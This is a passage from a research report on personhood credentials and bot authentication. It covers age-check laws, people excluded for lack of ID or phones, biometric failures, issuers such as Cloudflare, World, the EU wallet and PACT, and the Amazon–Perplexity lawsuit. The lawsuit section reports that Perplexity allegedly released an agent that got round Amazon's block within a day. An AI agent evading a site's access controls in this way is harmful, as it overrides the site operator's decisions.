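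In *Papers, Please*, Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) loaded the home pages of nearly 800,000 popular websites from Georgia and Texas, which had age-check laws, and from New York, which had none. They searched the pages for code from more than 60 companies that check ages, and found it on 1,650 sites when loading from Georgia, 1,602 from Texas and 619 from New York. Code from one company, Yoti, appeared on more than 60% of the sites with age-check code in Georgia and Texas.

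Of Yoti's 991 sites in Georgia, 701 appear to belong to one pornography company, Hammy Media, and 214 to another, Multi Media. If the other 76 sites all have different owners, Yoti has at most 78 customers there. That is only about a tenth of all customers if every non-Yoti site with a detected checking company also has a separate owner, though Yoti's true share is probably higher because some of those sites must share owners too. The concentration among checking companies therefore partly reflects concentration among pornography companies. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) identified 15 checking companies on adult sites in four European countries, so newcomers can still enter the market.

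But the number of sites matters more to a visitor than the number of contracts. If Yoti's software misjudges someone's face, it may repeat the error on several hundred sites. Yoti also collects device details and photographs of faces and documents, and passes some of the data to other companies. The privacy-preserving designs described earlier are meant to prevent this kind of data accumulation, which had already proved dangerous in Korea.

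Few sites seem to comply. Among sites that label themselves as adult, Minocha and colleagues detected age checks on 13.8% in Georgia and 14.2% in Texas. They looked only at home pages, and their method missed checks on 16 of 48 sites in a test sample, so the real share may be closer to a fifth.

*Papers, Please*, the Georgia Tech team's summary of its own study, describes a spill-over in which sites check ages in New York although no law there requires it. If so, rules in some places would be leading sites to demand credentials elsewhere. The evidence in the full paper is slight. Only 39 of the New York sites were labelled adult, and the most common company there, ID.me, was probably verifying identity for other purposes. Yoti appeared on 45 sites in New York and about 990 in each of the other two states, which suggests that most operators demand proof only where the law requires it.

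### Impersonation, abuse and who gets credentials first

Signing seems to curb impersonation more reliably than abuse, though the evidence is uneven. The strongest support comes from email. Domain owners can stop most forgeries of their exact domain by asking receivers to reject mail that fails the checks, but spammers pass the same checks using their own domains. The telephone figures show that abuse continues despite signing, but they count robocalls rather than false numbers, so they are weak evidence about impersonation. The age-check laws were never meant to prevent impersonation.

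Korea is an exception on both counts. Abusive language fell somewhat, probably because the check identified a person whom the police could punish and who could not easily become someone else. An offender can replace a domain or a rented phone number. But the Korean check also rewarded impersonation, because it relied on a registration number that anyone could copy and use to comment as somebody else. By 2011, thieves had the data of 35 million people. A cryptographic signature largely avoids this weakness as long as the key stays secret.

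Offenders get credentials before some legitimate users but not others. On the telephone network, robocallers are slightly less likely than other callers overall to have their calls signed, but much more likely than customers of small carriers with old equipment. Email probably follows the same pattern, since a spammer who sends millions of messages has more reason to learn the rules and get a credential than a club secretary who sends a few.

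No study has tracked both groups from the day a rule began, so it is uncertain how long this advantage lasts. It should shrink where a third party can enrol small users in bulk, as mailing services now do for clubs, but last longer where users lack a required document that nobody can supply for them, as with foreigners in Seoul.

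## Surveys and interviews: who cannot or will not enrol

Surveys and interviews can separate people who cannot enrol from people who will not, because researchers can ask them why they have no credential. Foreigners in Seoul could not comment on Korean sites because the state had never given them a registration number. Many of the people who gave up at the document check in Lin and colleagues' experiment probably had a passport they could have used. A server log records both groups as visitors without a credential, but they need different remedies. Easier enrolment would help the first group but not the second, who might accept a different issuer or a check that revealed less.

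### People without papers

The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that just over 800 million people, or one person in ten, have no official identification. More than half are children whose births nobody registered. The figure of 850 million that Adler and colleagues cited is out of date.

Adults who lack an identity document are concentrated in a few countries. *The Global Findex Database 2025*, a World Bank survey (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found that 95% of adults in low- and middle-income countries have one. In Sub-Saharan Africa the figure is about 80%, and in eight countries there it is below 70%. In several of those eight, women are less likely than men to have a document. In Niger, 43% of women and 63% of men have one.

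Interviewers in those eight countries asked people without official documents why they had none. The most common answers were cost, distance to the office and a lack of supporting papers. Only a small share said they were uncomfortable giving their personal information. In these countries, then, people lack official documents much more often because they cannot get them than because they refuse to.

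According to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, at least 90 of 175 countries require everyone to show a birth certificate when they register for an identity document. A child whose birth was not registered can therefore reach adulthood without identity documents, although at least 60 countries offer another way to register.

Migrants may not be eligible to enrol. In the same dataset, from 2021, non-nationals could register in at least 94 countries, a little over half of the total. Stateless people, whom no country recognises as citizens, are worse off because they have no home country to issue a passport. The UN refugee agency counted about 4.4 million of them at the end of 2024 and believes the true number is much higher. To include these people, a personhood scheme that relies on state documents needs an issuer that will accept other evidence, such as the word of someone who knows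 them, because a better app would not make them eligible.

### Phones that belong to somebody else

Far more adults lack a smartphone than lack identity documents. The World Bank's *Mobile phone ownership is widespread. Why is digital inclusion still lagging?* reports that about 80% of adults in East Asia and the Pacific own a smartphone, compared with 40% in South Asia and 33% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Across low- and middle-income countries, women are nine percentage points less likely than men to own a phone of any kind, and people in the poorest 40% of households are eight points less likely than everyone else. The gap for rural residents is 12 points.

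Cost is the main reason people lack a phone, but some choose not to have one. In Arab countries, half of adults without a smartphone told the World Bank that they could not afford one, while others commonly said they did not need one. In a few places, family disapproval is also an obstacle. In Pakistan, 40% of women without a phone cited this as a reason, and no men did.

Some people own a phone but don't fully control it. Klapper and colleagues found that 23% of phone owners in low- and middle-income countries use a SIM card registered in someone else's name. For these owners, a PACT anchor that vouched for people by phone number would vouch for the wrong person. In most countries, between 15% and 30% of owners whose phones have a password cannot change it themselves. Some have only forgotten how, but others may have a relative who controls the phone and would also control any credential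 stored on it.

Giving away phones is therefore a less reliable remedy than it seems. Klapper and colleagues cite an Indian programme in which nearly 40% of the women who received a phone lost control of it within a month. In a World Bank presentation, *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, Eichholtzer (2026) recommends credentials that need no smartphone, such as a printed QR code. That would help someone who shares a phone, but a printed code is easy to copy, so a site would need another way to check who is holding it.

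### Counting the losses

Turkey has figures for two of the four stages set out in the opening section. According to Eichholtzer, 86% of adults there own the national digital identity document, and 53% have used it to confirm their identity online. (The World Bank's earlier article gives 81% for ownership.) Of 1,000 adults:

- 140 do not own the document;
- 330 own it but have never used it online;
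- 530 have used it online.

Multiplying the two percentages would give the wrong answer, because the 53% is already a share of all adults.

If a Turkish railway demanded this document, it would exclude at least 14% of adults, and as many as 47% if none of the 330 who have not yet used it could do so when required. The actual share depends on why they have not used it. Some may lack a device or the skill, while others may never have needed to. The figures also do not separate people who were ineligible from those who never applied, or show how often the system refuses a valid user.

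Women can lag behind men in owning the identity document or in using it. Turkish women are 11 percentage points less likely than Turkish men to own the document and five points less likely to have used it. If there are equal numbers of men and women, about 63% of female owners have used it, compared with 61% of male owners, so the difficulty for Turkish women is in getting the document. In Brazil the ownership gap is one point but the gap in use is seven, so enrolling more women would leave most of the gap in use.

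Figures from separate questions are harder to combine. In Sub-Saharan Africa, about 80% of adults have an identity document and 33% have a smartphone. If the two were unrelated, 26% would have both, but the real share could be anywhere from 13% to 33%. It is probably near the top of that range, because many countries require a document to buy a SIM card. In Uganda, 79% of adults without a document reported difficulty getting a SIM card. Most people without a document therefore probably lack a smartphone too, and a document alone may not get them online. But by these figures, at least 70% of adults without a smartphone have a document.

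### Bodies that scanners cannot read

Biometric scans remove the need for identity documents, but some people are hard to scan. Larkin and DiResta (2026), in *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials*, recall that ageing caused biometric failures in the national identity systems they studied a year earlier. Manual work can have the same effect. Ide and Sharma (2025), in a study also titled *Personhood Credentials*, interviewed a man whose father's fingerprints had been worn smooth by construction work.

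Neither source gives a failure rate, and there is even less evidence on disabled people. Someone with damaged irises might still pass a fingerprint check, so much depends on whether the issuer offers a choice. India's Aadhaar system records ten fingerprints, two irises and a photograph of the face, while World relies on the iris alone.

Several of Ide and Sharma's participants wanted issuers to combine checks for extra security. Suppose 2% of people fail a face scan, 2% fail a fingerprint scan and the failures are unrelated. An issuer that demands both scans turns away about 400 in 10,000 applicants, while one that accepts either turns away only 4. Age can affect both scans, so the failures are probably somewhat related and the figure of 4 is probably too low. But whether an issuer demands both scans or accepts either would still matter far more to people who fail one than a small improvement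 in the scanner.

### Whom people trust to vouch for them

Ide and Sharma's study is the main evidence on how people feel about personhood credentials in particular. In October 2024 they interviewed 23 people, ten in the United States and nearly all the rest in Europe, for about 90 minutes each. Participants watched a short video about the credentials and discussed six situations in which they might need one, from opening a bank account to using a chatbot. They then sketched their own designs and answered a short questionnaire.

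Governments were the most trusted issuers overall, followed by nonprofit organisations. But preferences changed with the purpose, as a later talk by the same researchers, *Verifying Humanness*, sets out:

| Purpose | Preferred issuer | Reasons that participants gave |
|---|---|---|
| Government services | National or local government | It is familiar and can respond if something goes wrong |
| Social media | A private company under outside oversight | A government credential would add surveillance |
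| Health and financial claims | A nonprofit under government oversight, or a regulated company in the industry | It is accountable but less intrusive than the state |

The same person could welcome identity checks in one setting and reject them in another. A woman in Germany who earned money from online surveys wanted personhood checks on survey sites because she suspected that bots were taking her places, but she said she would not accept a government-issued credential for social media. A site that recognised only that issuer would record her as having no credential, although she might have been willing to show a different one. Offering a choice of issuers would address this kind of refusal, but it would also give touts more identities, as Porcelli's calculation showed.

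Other participants worried that a few issuers would hold too much power, or did not know what data an issuer would keep. One had heard of World's iris scans but preferred email because she knew what data it involved. She also lived too far from a scanner to use one conveniently, so she belongs both with those who cannot enrol and with those who will not.

Ide and Sharma attribute some of the scepticism to the newness of the technology and suggest clear labels, like those on food, to explain what each credential reveals. Better information may not be enough, because participants still raised these worries after a video, when all of them could identify the main purpose of a personhood credential, up from 85% before it. However, the question about purpose did not test whether they understood the privacy protections, so some of the fears may rest on mistakes. Some of the trust may too, as one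 participant trusted their bank as an issuer because of HIPAA, an American law that protects health records.

Some of the participants' proposals would shut other people out. To stop holders from selling or lending credentials, several suggested repeating the face or fingerprint scan periodically. The man with worn fingerprints would risk failing each time. Another proposal, to block access from unfamiliar devices, would hurt people who borrow a phone.

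### The case for refusing

In *The Digital Identity Event Horizon*, Diehm and Royer (2026) argue that distrust of digital identity is justified. They present more than four years of work by New Design Congress, a research organisation, with eight case studies and dozens of expert interviews. They find that identity systems are easy to defeat by social engineering, tricking people rather than breaking software. They also find that designers have not dealt with excessive collection of identity data, or with what happens when a hostile government or army gets hold of it.

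The report is openly a campaign document. Its foreword calls it "urgent and furious" and condemns readers who keep building such systems regardless. Its evidence can still be sound, but the examples vary in strength. Diehm and Royer dispute a 2014 claim that Estonia's digital identity system had seen no fraud in 12 years. They reply that a flaw introduced that year weakened the cryptography of more than 750,000 Estonian identity cards and went unnoticed for three years. That is a serious failure of the system itself. They also cite money laundering at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, but better identity cards would probably not have prevented it, because staff accepted poor documentation and ignored warning signs.

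Diehm and Royer also define digital identity very broadly, so that it can include an advertising profile or an IP address. Harm done with such data is weak evidence about a credential that reveals neither a name nor a history. They want systems to keep different parts of a person's identity separate so that one breach is not a catastrophe, and they do not reject digital identity altogether. The separate pseudonyms in Adler and colleagues' proposal would provide some of this separation.

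Their strongest point about exclusion is that families and neighbours in much of the world share phones, which contradicts the assumption that each device has one user. This agrees with the World Bank's data, in which Klapper and colleagues found that 49% of South Asian adults without their own phone use somebody else's. Interviews with experts can show that people have good reasons to refuse to enrol, but not how many do.

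### What people say and what they do

High enrolment is weak evidence of willingness. Larkin and DiResta concluded from seven national systems that people often enrol because they need the identity for essential services. Enrolment figures don't distinguish someone who objects but wants a pension from someone who enrolled willingly. Private issuers' totals can also overstate how many people have enrolled. Humanity Protocol, which scans palms, reported more than 8 million identities, but its founder confirmed that just under a million belonged to verified humans.

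Stated preferences are an unreliable guide to what people will do at a login page, because people can express them without acting on them. In Ide and Sharma's questionnaire, a government document was the most popular basis for a credential in four of the six situations. When Lin and colleagues asked people to provide one, about three-quarters gave up, though they stood to lose only access to a film clip.

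*Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) comes closer to real decisions by asking about particular websites. Its 1,107 users each considered 20 sites and chose the credentials they considered necessary for each, then any others they would disclose. The researchers counted both groups as credentials the person would disclose, assuming that people are generally willing to show what they consider necessary. That assumption is reasonable for a tax office, but a newspaper reader might agree that an age check is necessary for some articles and still close the page.

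Recruitment is a bigger problem, because people without papers, a device or confidence online are unlikely to join a study that recruits through social media and paid research platforms, as Ide and Sharma's did. Of their 23 participants, 87% had a university degree, 65% had a background in technology and none was older than 54. The World Bank reached many of the people such a study misses by interviewing in person in 75 countries. In rich countries, where many of the new credentials will arrive first, it interviewed by phone, which tends to miss people who don't have one.

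Hardly anyone seems to have asked the public about letting an AI agent act under their identity. A useful survey would have to cover specific actions, because a general question about trust in agents would miss differences between them. For example, someone might let an assistant use their credential to buy a €60 ticket but not to open an account in their name.

Surveys and interviews leave out almost entirely the people who run small bots and open-source agents. Their reasons for not signing requests matter because the same unsigned request could come from a hobbyist who owns no domain or from one who owns a domain but does not want every site to recognise them. Many publish their code with a contact address, so a researcher could ask a few hundred of them whether they could publish a key, whether they would, and whether a $100 registration fee would make them stop.

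## Case studies: who issues credentials and who can refuse them

A hobbyist who publishes a key and pays a $100 fee still needs somebody to accept the result. Cloudflare, World, Amazon, the EU's member states and the companies behind PACT all decide whom to accept, or soon will. The main questions in each case are who sets the admission rule, whom they can refuse or later remove, on what grounds, how a refused party can appeal, and what alternatives that party has. Published rules answer some of these questions, but disputes are better evidence because they show how an institution behaves when somebody objects. So far, only World and Amazon provide much evidence from disputes.

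### Cloudflare's approved bots

Any operator can sign with Web Bot Auth, but a site learns very little from a signature from an unknown address. Cloudflare keeps two lists, verified bots and signed agents, that make some operators known to every site on its network, and it alone decides who is on them. Verified bots mostly do work such as indexing pages for the companies that run them. Signed agents, according to Cloudflare, must generally take their directions from end users, run on a platform that signs their requests, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first four, in August 2025, were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Open-source tools can therefore qualify, though few volunteer projects have a company like Block behind them.

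An operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, because Cloudflare looked for each bot in a sample of its own traffic. If booking a train takes 40 requests, a private agent would need more than 25 bookings a day to qualify. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* adds that Cloudflare removes a bot from the list when its traffic goes quiet and restores it when the traffic returns. The blog calls the programme "quality control for paying customers, and gatekeeping in the broader web context", and both descriptions seem fair.

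Cloudflare can reject an application, or remove a bot that breaches the policy from its global allowlist. It has published two accounts of how a rejected operator finds out why. In one, the dashboard gives no reason and the operator has to ask customer support. In the other, *Signed agents*, the operator can open the submission and read the reason. Either way, the operator has to take the matter up with Cloudflare, which made the decision.

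Removing a platform also affects everyone who uses it. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* acknowledges that a site may trust an intermediary without trusting all its users. It describes an experiment with forwarding information about the user so that sites can act against the person responsible.

A rejected operator can keep signing its requests and ask individual sites to admit it. A university could do this to study 20 newspapers, but it would be impractical for a study of 200,000 sites. Cloudflare also has a conflict of interest because it rents out a remote browser that is on the signed-agents list alongside its competitors' browsers. Nothing suggests that Cloudflare has treated competitors unfairly, but an outside reviewer would make it easier to believe that the process is fair.

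### Identity and the price of a page

Cloudflare also wants agents to pay. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, describes a system in which a signature identifies who is asking for a page and a protocol called x402 lets the agent pay in the same exchange. The paper suggests that a recipe site could charge a fraction of a cent per page. At a tenth of a cent, an assistant that reads 50 recipes for Ana would spend five cents, while a researcher who copies ten million pages would owe $10,000.

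The EFF warns that once sites can reliably identify bots, they can block competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid. A site that admitted only bots on an approved list could charge them all a licence fee, which would shut out researchers, archivists and startups that cannot afford one. The EFF also mentions accessibility tools and investigations into discrimination. It accepts that AI bots can knock sites offline and supports the IETF group's work on protecting sites from overload.

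Galilee and colleagues reply that anyone can implement the standards, and that site owners choose their own identity providers, payment processors and agents, with Cloudflare as one option among several. This is true of the protocol, but the EFF worries mainly about how sites will use that choice. An owner who faces hundreds of unfamiliar crawlers will probably rely on a ready-made list and keep the default settings, and Cloudflare writes the list and sets the defaults for much of the web.

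The EFF's case also has a gap, because it is a prediction with no count of archivists whom signatures have shut out. Sites could already block crawlers by IP address or put their pages behind a paid login. Signatures might even help an archive, since a newspaper that blocks every unfamiliar bot could make an exception for the Internet Archive if it could be sure the request was genuine. Much depends on whether sites make such exceptions for free. A public register of which kinds of crawler Cloudflare's customers admit, refuse and charge would help settle the argument.

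### World and its regulators

World is the largest private issuer of personhood credentials. Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's head Sam Altman co-founded, develops its iris scanners, called Orbs. World reported about 12 million verified people in May 2025, when it opened in the United States, and has since reported about 18 million. That is roughly two in every 1,000 people worldwide. A site that admitted only World's users would lose nearly all its visitors, so for now a person whom World refuses loses very little.

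World requires applicants to be adults, get to an Orb and have an iris that does not match any earlier applicant's. The iris condition becomes harder to apply fairly as the scheme grows, because the system compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If one comparison in a trillion produced a false match (a rate chosen for illustration), about 18 newcomers in a million would be wrongly refused as duplicates with 18 million people enrolled, and about 1,000 in a million with a billion enrolled. Someone wrongly refused would struggle to appeal, because World deliberately keeps no name with the earlier scan, and a name could show that the scan belonged to someone else.

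Regulators have mostly objected to how World treats the people it accepts. Spain's data protection authority halted its scans in March 2024 after complaints that it had scanned children and did not let people withdraw consent. Two months later Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop, after finding that it collected face and iris images it did not need. In January 2025 Brazil barred it from paying people for scans, on the grounds that payment could undermine free consent. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, and that November Thailand ordered it to delete the data of about 1.2 million people.

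These orders protected people from the issuer, but they also blocked others in those countries who may have wanted its credential. If sites had depended on World, Kenyan or Thai users could have lost access to them over a dispute that wasn't their fault. A site that accepts a private issuer therefore needs a second one, if only because a regulator may shut down the first.

The right to have data deleted also conflicts with the limit of one credential per person. If Ana could delete her iris record and enrol again the next day, she could escape a ban. World lets people delete the record but imposes a six-month wait, which slows this kind of evasion but doesn't prevent it.

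In March 2026 World released AgentKit, a set of tools that lets a holder attach proof of personhood to an AI agent. A site can then apply one limit to each person, however many agents that person runs. The railway could limit each person to two cheap tickets without checking whether Ana or her assistant bought them. But an agent that belongs to a university has no individual whose iris scan could provide that proof.

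### The state as issuer

The EU Digital Identity Wallet has a much firmer legal basis. Regulation 2024/1183, which amended the EU's law on electronic identity, requires every member state to provide at least one wallet by late December 2026. The wallet must be free for individuals, and a state can build it, commission it or recognise a private one. Italy has had a national wallet in its public-services app since 2024, while Germany set its launch for 2 January 2027, just after the deadline.

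The regulation covers citizens, residents and businesses, but the wallet is of little use without identity data, and each state's identity scheme determines who has that data. A foreign student with a residence permit may therefore qualify sooner in one country than in another. A tourist, a customer in Morocco or a migrant without papers has no claim to a wallet. States can choose to cover more people. Estonia has sold a digital identity to non-residents since 2014, mainly so that they can run companies there.

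The regulation lists three grounds for revoking a wallet: the user asks, its security has failed, or the user has died (or, for a company, closed). The identity data inside the wallet is less protected from revocation, because its provider can set further grounds in a published policy. A user whose data is revoked can still open the wallet but cannot use it to prove who they are.

In November 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards for a good reason, the cryptographic flaw that Diehm and Royer discuss. Cardholders could get new certificates online or at an office. But a government could also use this power against its critics. In February 2023 Nicaragua's government stripped more than 300 critics of their nationality, and a personhood scheme that relied on Nicaraguan papers would presumably have cut them off too. EU residents can challenge such a decision in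 court, which is slow but a stronger right than being able to complain to customer support.

The regulation also contains the kind of rule that Peppet trusts most. It makes the wallet voluntary and forbids anyone to restrict or worsen access to public or private services for people who do not use one. On a plain reading, a railway in the EU could not make the wallet the only way to buy a ticket. Sites must also accept a pseudonym unless the law requires them to identify the user.

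Courts have had little chance to interpret this rule, and a site might satisfy it with an alternative that works but takes ten times as long. The rule also protects people from being refused for lacking a wallet, but not for lacking every accepted credential. A site could accept the wallet, World and a bank login, and still turn away someone who has none of them. But the rule binds sites as well as issuers, which makes it stronger than the advice in the Web Bot Auth draft, and lawmakers elsewhere could copy it.

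### PACT's missing rules

PACT does not yet have an admission rule. Its backers have described what an anchor does, but nobody has settled who may become one or who could expel one. Critics see this as the decision that matters most, and want the backers to make it before browsers ship the technology. They have four main demands:

- many independent issuers, with a proper accreditation process and an appeal for anyone refused a token;
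- a firm guarantee that nobody can link a person's visits;
- a promise that sites will never penalise visitors without tokens, only speed up those who have them;
- an exemption for measurement, research, archiving and accessibility tools.

Mozilla has a good answer to part of the first demand. Any website that knows its users could act as an anchor, each moderator would choose which anchors to accept, and each site would choose its moderator. A new anchor could therefore start with one willing moderator, without permission from a dominant company. Mozilla concedes that this cannot reverse the web's existing pressure towards centralisation.

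Appeals are a harder problem. Suppose Ana can no longer get into the railway's site. Her email host may have stopped endorsing her, or the moderator may have dropped the host or declined to renew her credential. To protect her from tracking, the system prevents the moderator from looking up her anchor or her past visits. The moderator therefore has no record to review, and Ana lacks most of the evidence she would need to contest a mistake. She can't try another moderator either, because Mozilla limits each site to one (otherwise the set of moderators a person uses could identify them).

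A moderator that cannot see which anchor vouched for an abuser will tend to accept only famous anchors, and Mozilla admits that this could create a new kind of gatekeeper. It suggests scoring anchors with Prio, a system that adds up people's answers without revealing any of them. In a simplified example, Ana's browser records a 1 because she used a certain anchor, then splits it into two random-looking numbers, 58 and −57, for two separate servers. Ben used a different anchor, so his browser splits a 0 into −12 and 12. The first server's total is 46 and the second's is −45. Together they make 1, the number of people who used the anchor, without revealing to either server who that was. A second count, limited to abusive visits, would give the anchor's rate of abuse.

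Scoring anchors would work well for a large email host but poorly for a newcomer. If an anchor has vouched for 20 visits and one was abusive, its true rate of abuse could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so a cautious moderator would have little reason to keep it. Scoring can help moderators remove bad anchors, but new anchors would also need a trial period in which moderators accept some uncertainty.

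On the third demand, Mozilla offers the fallback to CAPTCHAs and logins but does not promise how sites will treat people who use it. Mozilla could not enforce such a promise because it does not run the sites. Mozilla comes closer to meeting the fourth demand, because an agent's operator could run its own anchor and vouch for its agents, or an agent could carry its user's credential. An archive could use the first route if moderators accepted its anchor. This would let it ask for admission, which is less than the exemption critics want.

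### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to refuse

A credential helps only if the site admits its holder. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, is the leading test of whether a shopping agent must identify itself and whether a shop may then turn it away. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. On 31 October, Kaba (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued in November.

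Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports Perplexity's position that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so it may buy whatever the user may buy. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which identify themselves to restaurants and leave out those that do not want to take part. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to opposite answers about whether a shop can refuse an agent, because a shop normally chooses its business partners but not its customers' browsers.

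On 9 March 2026 a district court in California barred Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from Amazon accounts, ruling that the user's permission was not enough without Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold eight days later. On 4 August the appeals court threw the order out. Amazon asked on 18 August for the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court's 10 September decision left the August ruling in place.

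The August ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. Rijo notes that the judges found the clearest account of this in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which Mozilla also joined. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user accesses Amazon. A similar California law did not help Amazon for the same reason.

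Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that other facts could change the result, for example if an AI company's own servers communicated directly with the shop's. Acme's servers do this because Acme runs Ana's assistant in a data centre. The ruling therefore protects Acme much less than it protects a hobbyist whose agent runs on a laptop. Admission programmes, by contrast, suit large hosted platforms best, so an operator may soon have to choose between easier approval and a stronger legal defence.

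The judges did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. They left open claims under contract and tort law, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Amazon can therefore require agents to identify themselves and reserve the right to refuse them. But it probably can no longer use hacking law against an agent that, like Comet, works through the user's computer. Goldman also asks what the ruling means for users, since the court named them as the people doing the accessing. If Ana's agent breaks a shop's rules, the shop may close her account or sue her.

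Amazon soon used its remaining powers against Meta and Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that in September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent had violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords. On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Both the block and the complaint relied on contract law.

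Identifying itself might not have helped Muse. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon had already added a rule against ChatGPT-User, an OpenAI agent that identifies itself by name. An operator that expects to be refused has a strong reason to hide its agent, which gives shops that discover it more reason to refuse all agents. Amazon's motives are also mixed, because it has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Cooley reports that the appeals judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its argument that Perplexity's assistant might not pick the best price.

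A shopper whose assistant is blocked can simply close it and shop by hand, or go to another store. Doing without the assistant is a real loss for someone who relies on it because of a disability, but a milder one than losing access to the store. The assistant's operator can only negotiate, sue or try to evade the block, and small operators can rarely afford the first two.

### How web certificates handle bad issuers

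Hundreds of millions of websites already have credentials called certificates, in which a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular web address. A browser checks the certificate before showing that a connection is secure. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of the authorities they trust. They sometimes remove an authority, and losing its place on these lists leaves it with almost nothing to sell.

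The browser makers have used this power several times. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used them to spy on people in Iran. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a much bigger company, after years of smaller failures. Entrust's customers had several months to move to another authority.

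Moving is easy partly because of Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that Mozilla and the EFF helped to found. It opened to the public in December 2015 and issues free certificates, using software to check automatically that an applicant controls the address. Over the next five years, the share of pages that Firefox loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 40% to about 80%. Let's Encrypt was not the only cause, but it removed the main excuse small sites had for not encrypting. Chrome began to label all unencrypted sites "Not secure" only in July 2018, after free certificates had become common. That order is worth copying in other schemes, which could make a credential free and easy to get before they penalise its absence, if they penalise it at all.

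Even Let's Encrypt at first needed an established authority, IdenTrust, to vouch for its certificates, because browsers did not yet recognise Let's Encrypt itself. The major lists of trusted authorities did not all include it in its own right until 2018. A new PACT anchor might need a similar sponsor.

Credentials for people are harder to issue in this way. Software can check in seconds whether someone controls a web address, and one owner can hold 50 certificates without causing harm. A personhood credential is worthless if one person can hold 50, so no issuer can hand them out as freely. Mistakes are also easier to catch with certificates, because authorities record each certificate in public logs, where a site's owner can spot a false one. PACT hides which anchor vouched for whom, and a public log of people would severely harm privacy.

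The lists also concentrate power. In 2022, after sanctions led some authorities to stop serving Russian sites, Russia set up its own authority, but the major browsers do not trust it. Sites that used it had to ask visitors to install a Russian browser or change their settings. PACT would spread such decisions over many moderators, which would make it harder to shut anyone out everywhere at once, including a bad issuer. Few moderators would investigate an issuer as thoroughly as Google and Mozilla do.

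### Could anyone still build their own browser?

Cloudflare's test requires that anyone, from anywhere, can reach the web with a home-made device and browser, and not all of the five cases pass it.

| Case | What happens to a home-made browser or device | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's lists | It can sign its requests, but may have too little traffic to get listed | Passes only where sites also admit unlisted visitors |
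| World | Its owner still needs an Orb and a phone that runs World's app | Fails wherever a site accepts nothing else |
| EU wallet | It cannot hold state identity data without a certified wallet | Fails on its own, but the law requires sites to offer another way in |
| PACT | It can take part if it follows the protocol and its owner has an accepted account | Passes, unless moderators accept only device makers as anchors |
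| Amazon | Comet is a new browser, and Amazon objects to its main feature | Fails at that store for anyone who wants to use the assistant |

The results depend mostly on how sites use a scheme and whether they keep another way to get access. PACT could pass in 2027 and fail in 2030 even if its protocol stays the same. The EU wallet does better than it would on its technology alone because a law limits what sites can demand.

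The test covers only devices and software, so a scheme could pass it while excluding a refugee who has an ordinary phone but no papers. "Anyone, from anywhere" should include her, but a designer who only checks whether an unusual browser works will not notice that she is excluded. A better test would also check whether a person with no documents, no existing accounts and a borrowed phone can get in.

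Cloudflare has written that the industry should stop if device attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal. It has not said who would decide whether this had happened. It could start on its own network by refusing to offer customers a rule that admits only attested devices, and by publishing how many sites turn away every visitor without a credential.

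## Incident records: does identity make AI misuse accountable?

The main argument for tolerating these exclusions is that credentials will make people answer for what their AI agents do. Incident records are a fairly direct test of that claim, because they show what information people responding to real harm lacked and whether a credential would have provided it. But the records cover only misuse that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and many come from companies reporting on their own products, so they cannot show how common any kind of misuse is.

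### Tracing, stopping, deterring and redress

Suppose a fraudster uses an AI agent to claim €1,000 from the railway for delays that never happened. To hold him accountable, the railway has to trace the claims to a person or company, stop that party from returning, deter others from trying the same fraud, and get its money back.

Tracing a fraudster means identifying him, but investigators can start from payments or network records instead of a credential. The railway can stop fraud without learning a name, by turning away the holder of an anonymous credential or rejecting a claim because the train ran on time. To get redress from the fraudster, it needs his name and a court that can reach him, and he needs enough money to pay. An insurer might cover the loss without any of these, but that would not hold the fraudster accountable.

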